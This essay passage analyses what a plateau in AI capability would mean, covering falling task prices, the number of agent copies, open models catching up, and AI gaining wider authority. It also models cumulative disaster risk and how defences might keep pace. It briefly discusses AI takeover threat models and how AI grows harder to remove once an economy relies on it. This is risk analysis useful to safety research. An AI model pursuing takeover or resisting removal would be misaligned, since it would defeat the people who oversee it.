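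The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. A plateau would bring no new levels, so the slower rate is a better guide. At 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about 46 cents in three years. At 4.7-fold it would cost nearly $10, which is still cheap enough for people to use an AI that nobody has improved for many attacks and many office jobs.

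Other ways of measuring prices give much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved over a year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer reasoning models produced enough extra text per task to cancel out the lower price of the text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated price falls of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

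During a plateau, buyers would have no new models to switch to that produce more text per task, so falling text prices might finally make each task cheaper. But prices could also rise for a time. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, and a plateau might scare those investors away.

The number of copies could grow very large even if AI never improved again. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that if chips made through 2027 all ran a cheaper model day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. They don't know whether there will be enough demand for that many agents. If a plateau left companies with more agents than they could sell, anyone could probably hire thousands of them for very little.

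The futurist Ramez Naam, however, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will be dramatically more capable (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). If he is right, extra copies would matter most for jobs that can be split into separate pieces, such as scanning a million computers for a known flaw or reading every citizen's messages. They would help less with a takeover, which requires carrying out one coherent plan over months.

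Open models would also catch up with frontier models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that gap stayed the same, people could run a model as good as the best on a home computer about a year into a plateau.

This would help novices who want to make weapons but hinder a small group that hoped to keep the best AI to itself. A government would also have less reason to attack a rival's data centres if its own researchers could download an equally good model.

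Better tools could raise the plateau. Software that checked an agent's work and corrected its course might let a Level 2 model finish projects that now require Level 3. An automated laboratory could do the hands-on lab work that a novice can't. If the definition of a plateau included tools, nobody could be sure of having reached one until the tools could no longer be improved.

Giving AI more authority may be the most worrying of these changes, because it can open a route without AI gaining any new skill. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. They know of no good examples in which worries about jobs led to a permanent ban on automating a whole field. The Luddites, for instance, failed to stop textile machinery in England. Some limits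 on automation do last, such as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

An army that would refuse to use a new AI for missile warning might well accept the same model after ten years of experience with it. By then the army would know the model's everyday mistakes, but if those years had been peaceful, it still wouldn't know how the model behaved in a real crisis.

The main reason to welcome a plateau is that it could help defences keep up with AI. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight of AI can keep working for thousands of years, because each new capability may bring a dangerous period before safety methods catch up. If AI stopped gaining new capabilities, there would be far fewer of these periods. Even a temporary plateau could help. Haggstrom imagines an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070, which might give researchers enough time to work out how to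 give AI safe goals.

Slow damage is harder to defend against because it may not cause an accident that alerts people in time. Vredenburgh suggests learning from central banks, which run stress tests to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A government could, for example, test whether its hospitals would still work if the AI they relied on failed for a week.

How quickly defences improve could matter more than how dangerous the first year of a plateau is. Suppose the open routes carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year, which is another invented figure. If that risk stays constant, the chance of disaster is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If better defences halve the yearly risk every decade, the chance is about 2% at most, however long the plateau lasts. If AI becomes cheaper and is given wider authority, and this raises the yearly risk, even a century on the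 plateau could be very dangerous.

People might not build those defences if they thought a plateau had already made them safe. Cappelen and colleagues write that a technical plateau "requires very little of us" to avoid doom, and that safety researchers could turn to less dramatic problems such as misinformation. That follows from their definition of a plateau, but a halt at Level 2 would require much more of us, because governments would still have to prepare for engineered pandemics and keep untested AI out of decisions about nuclear weapons.
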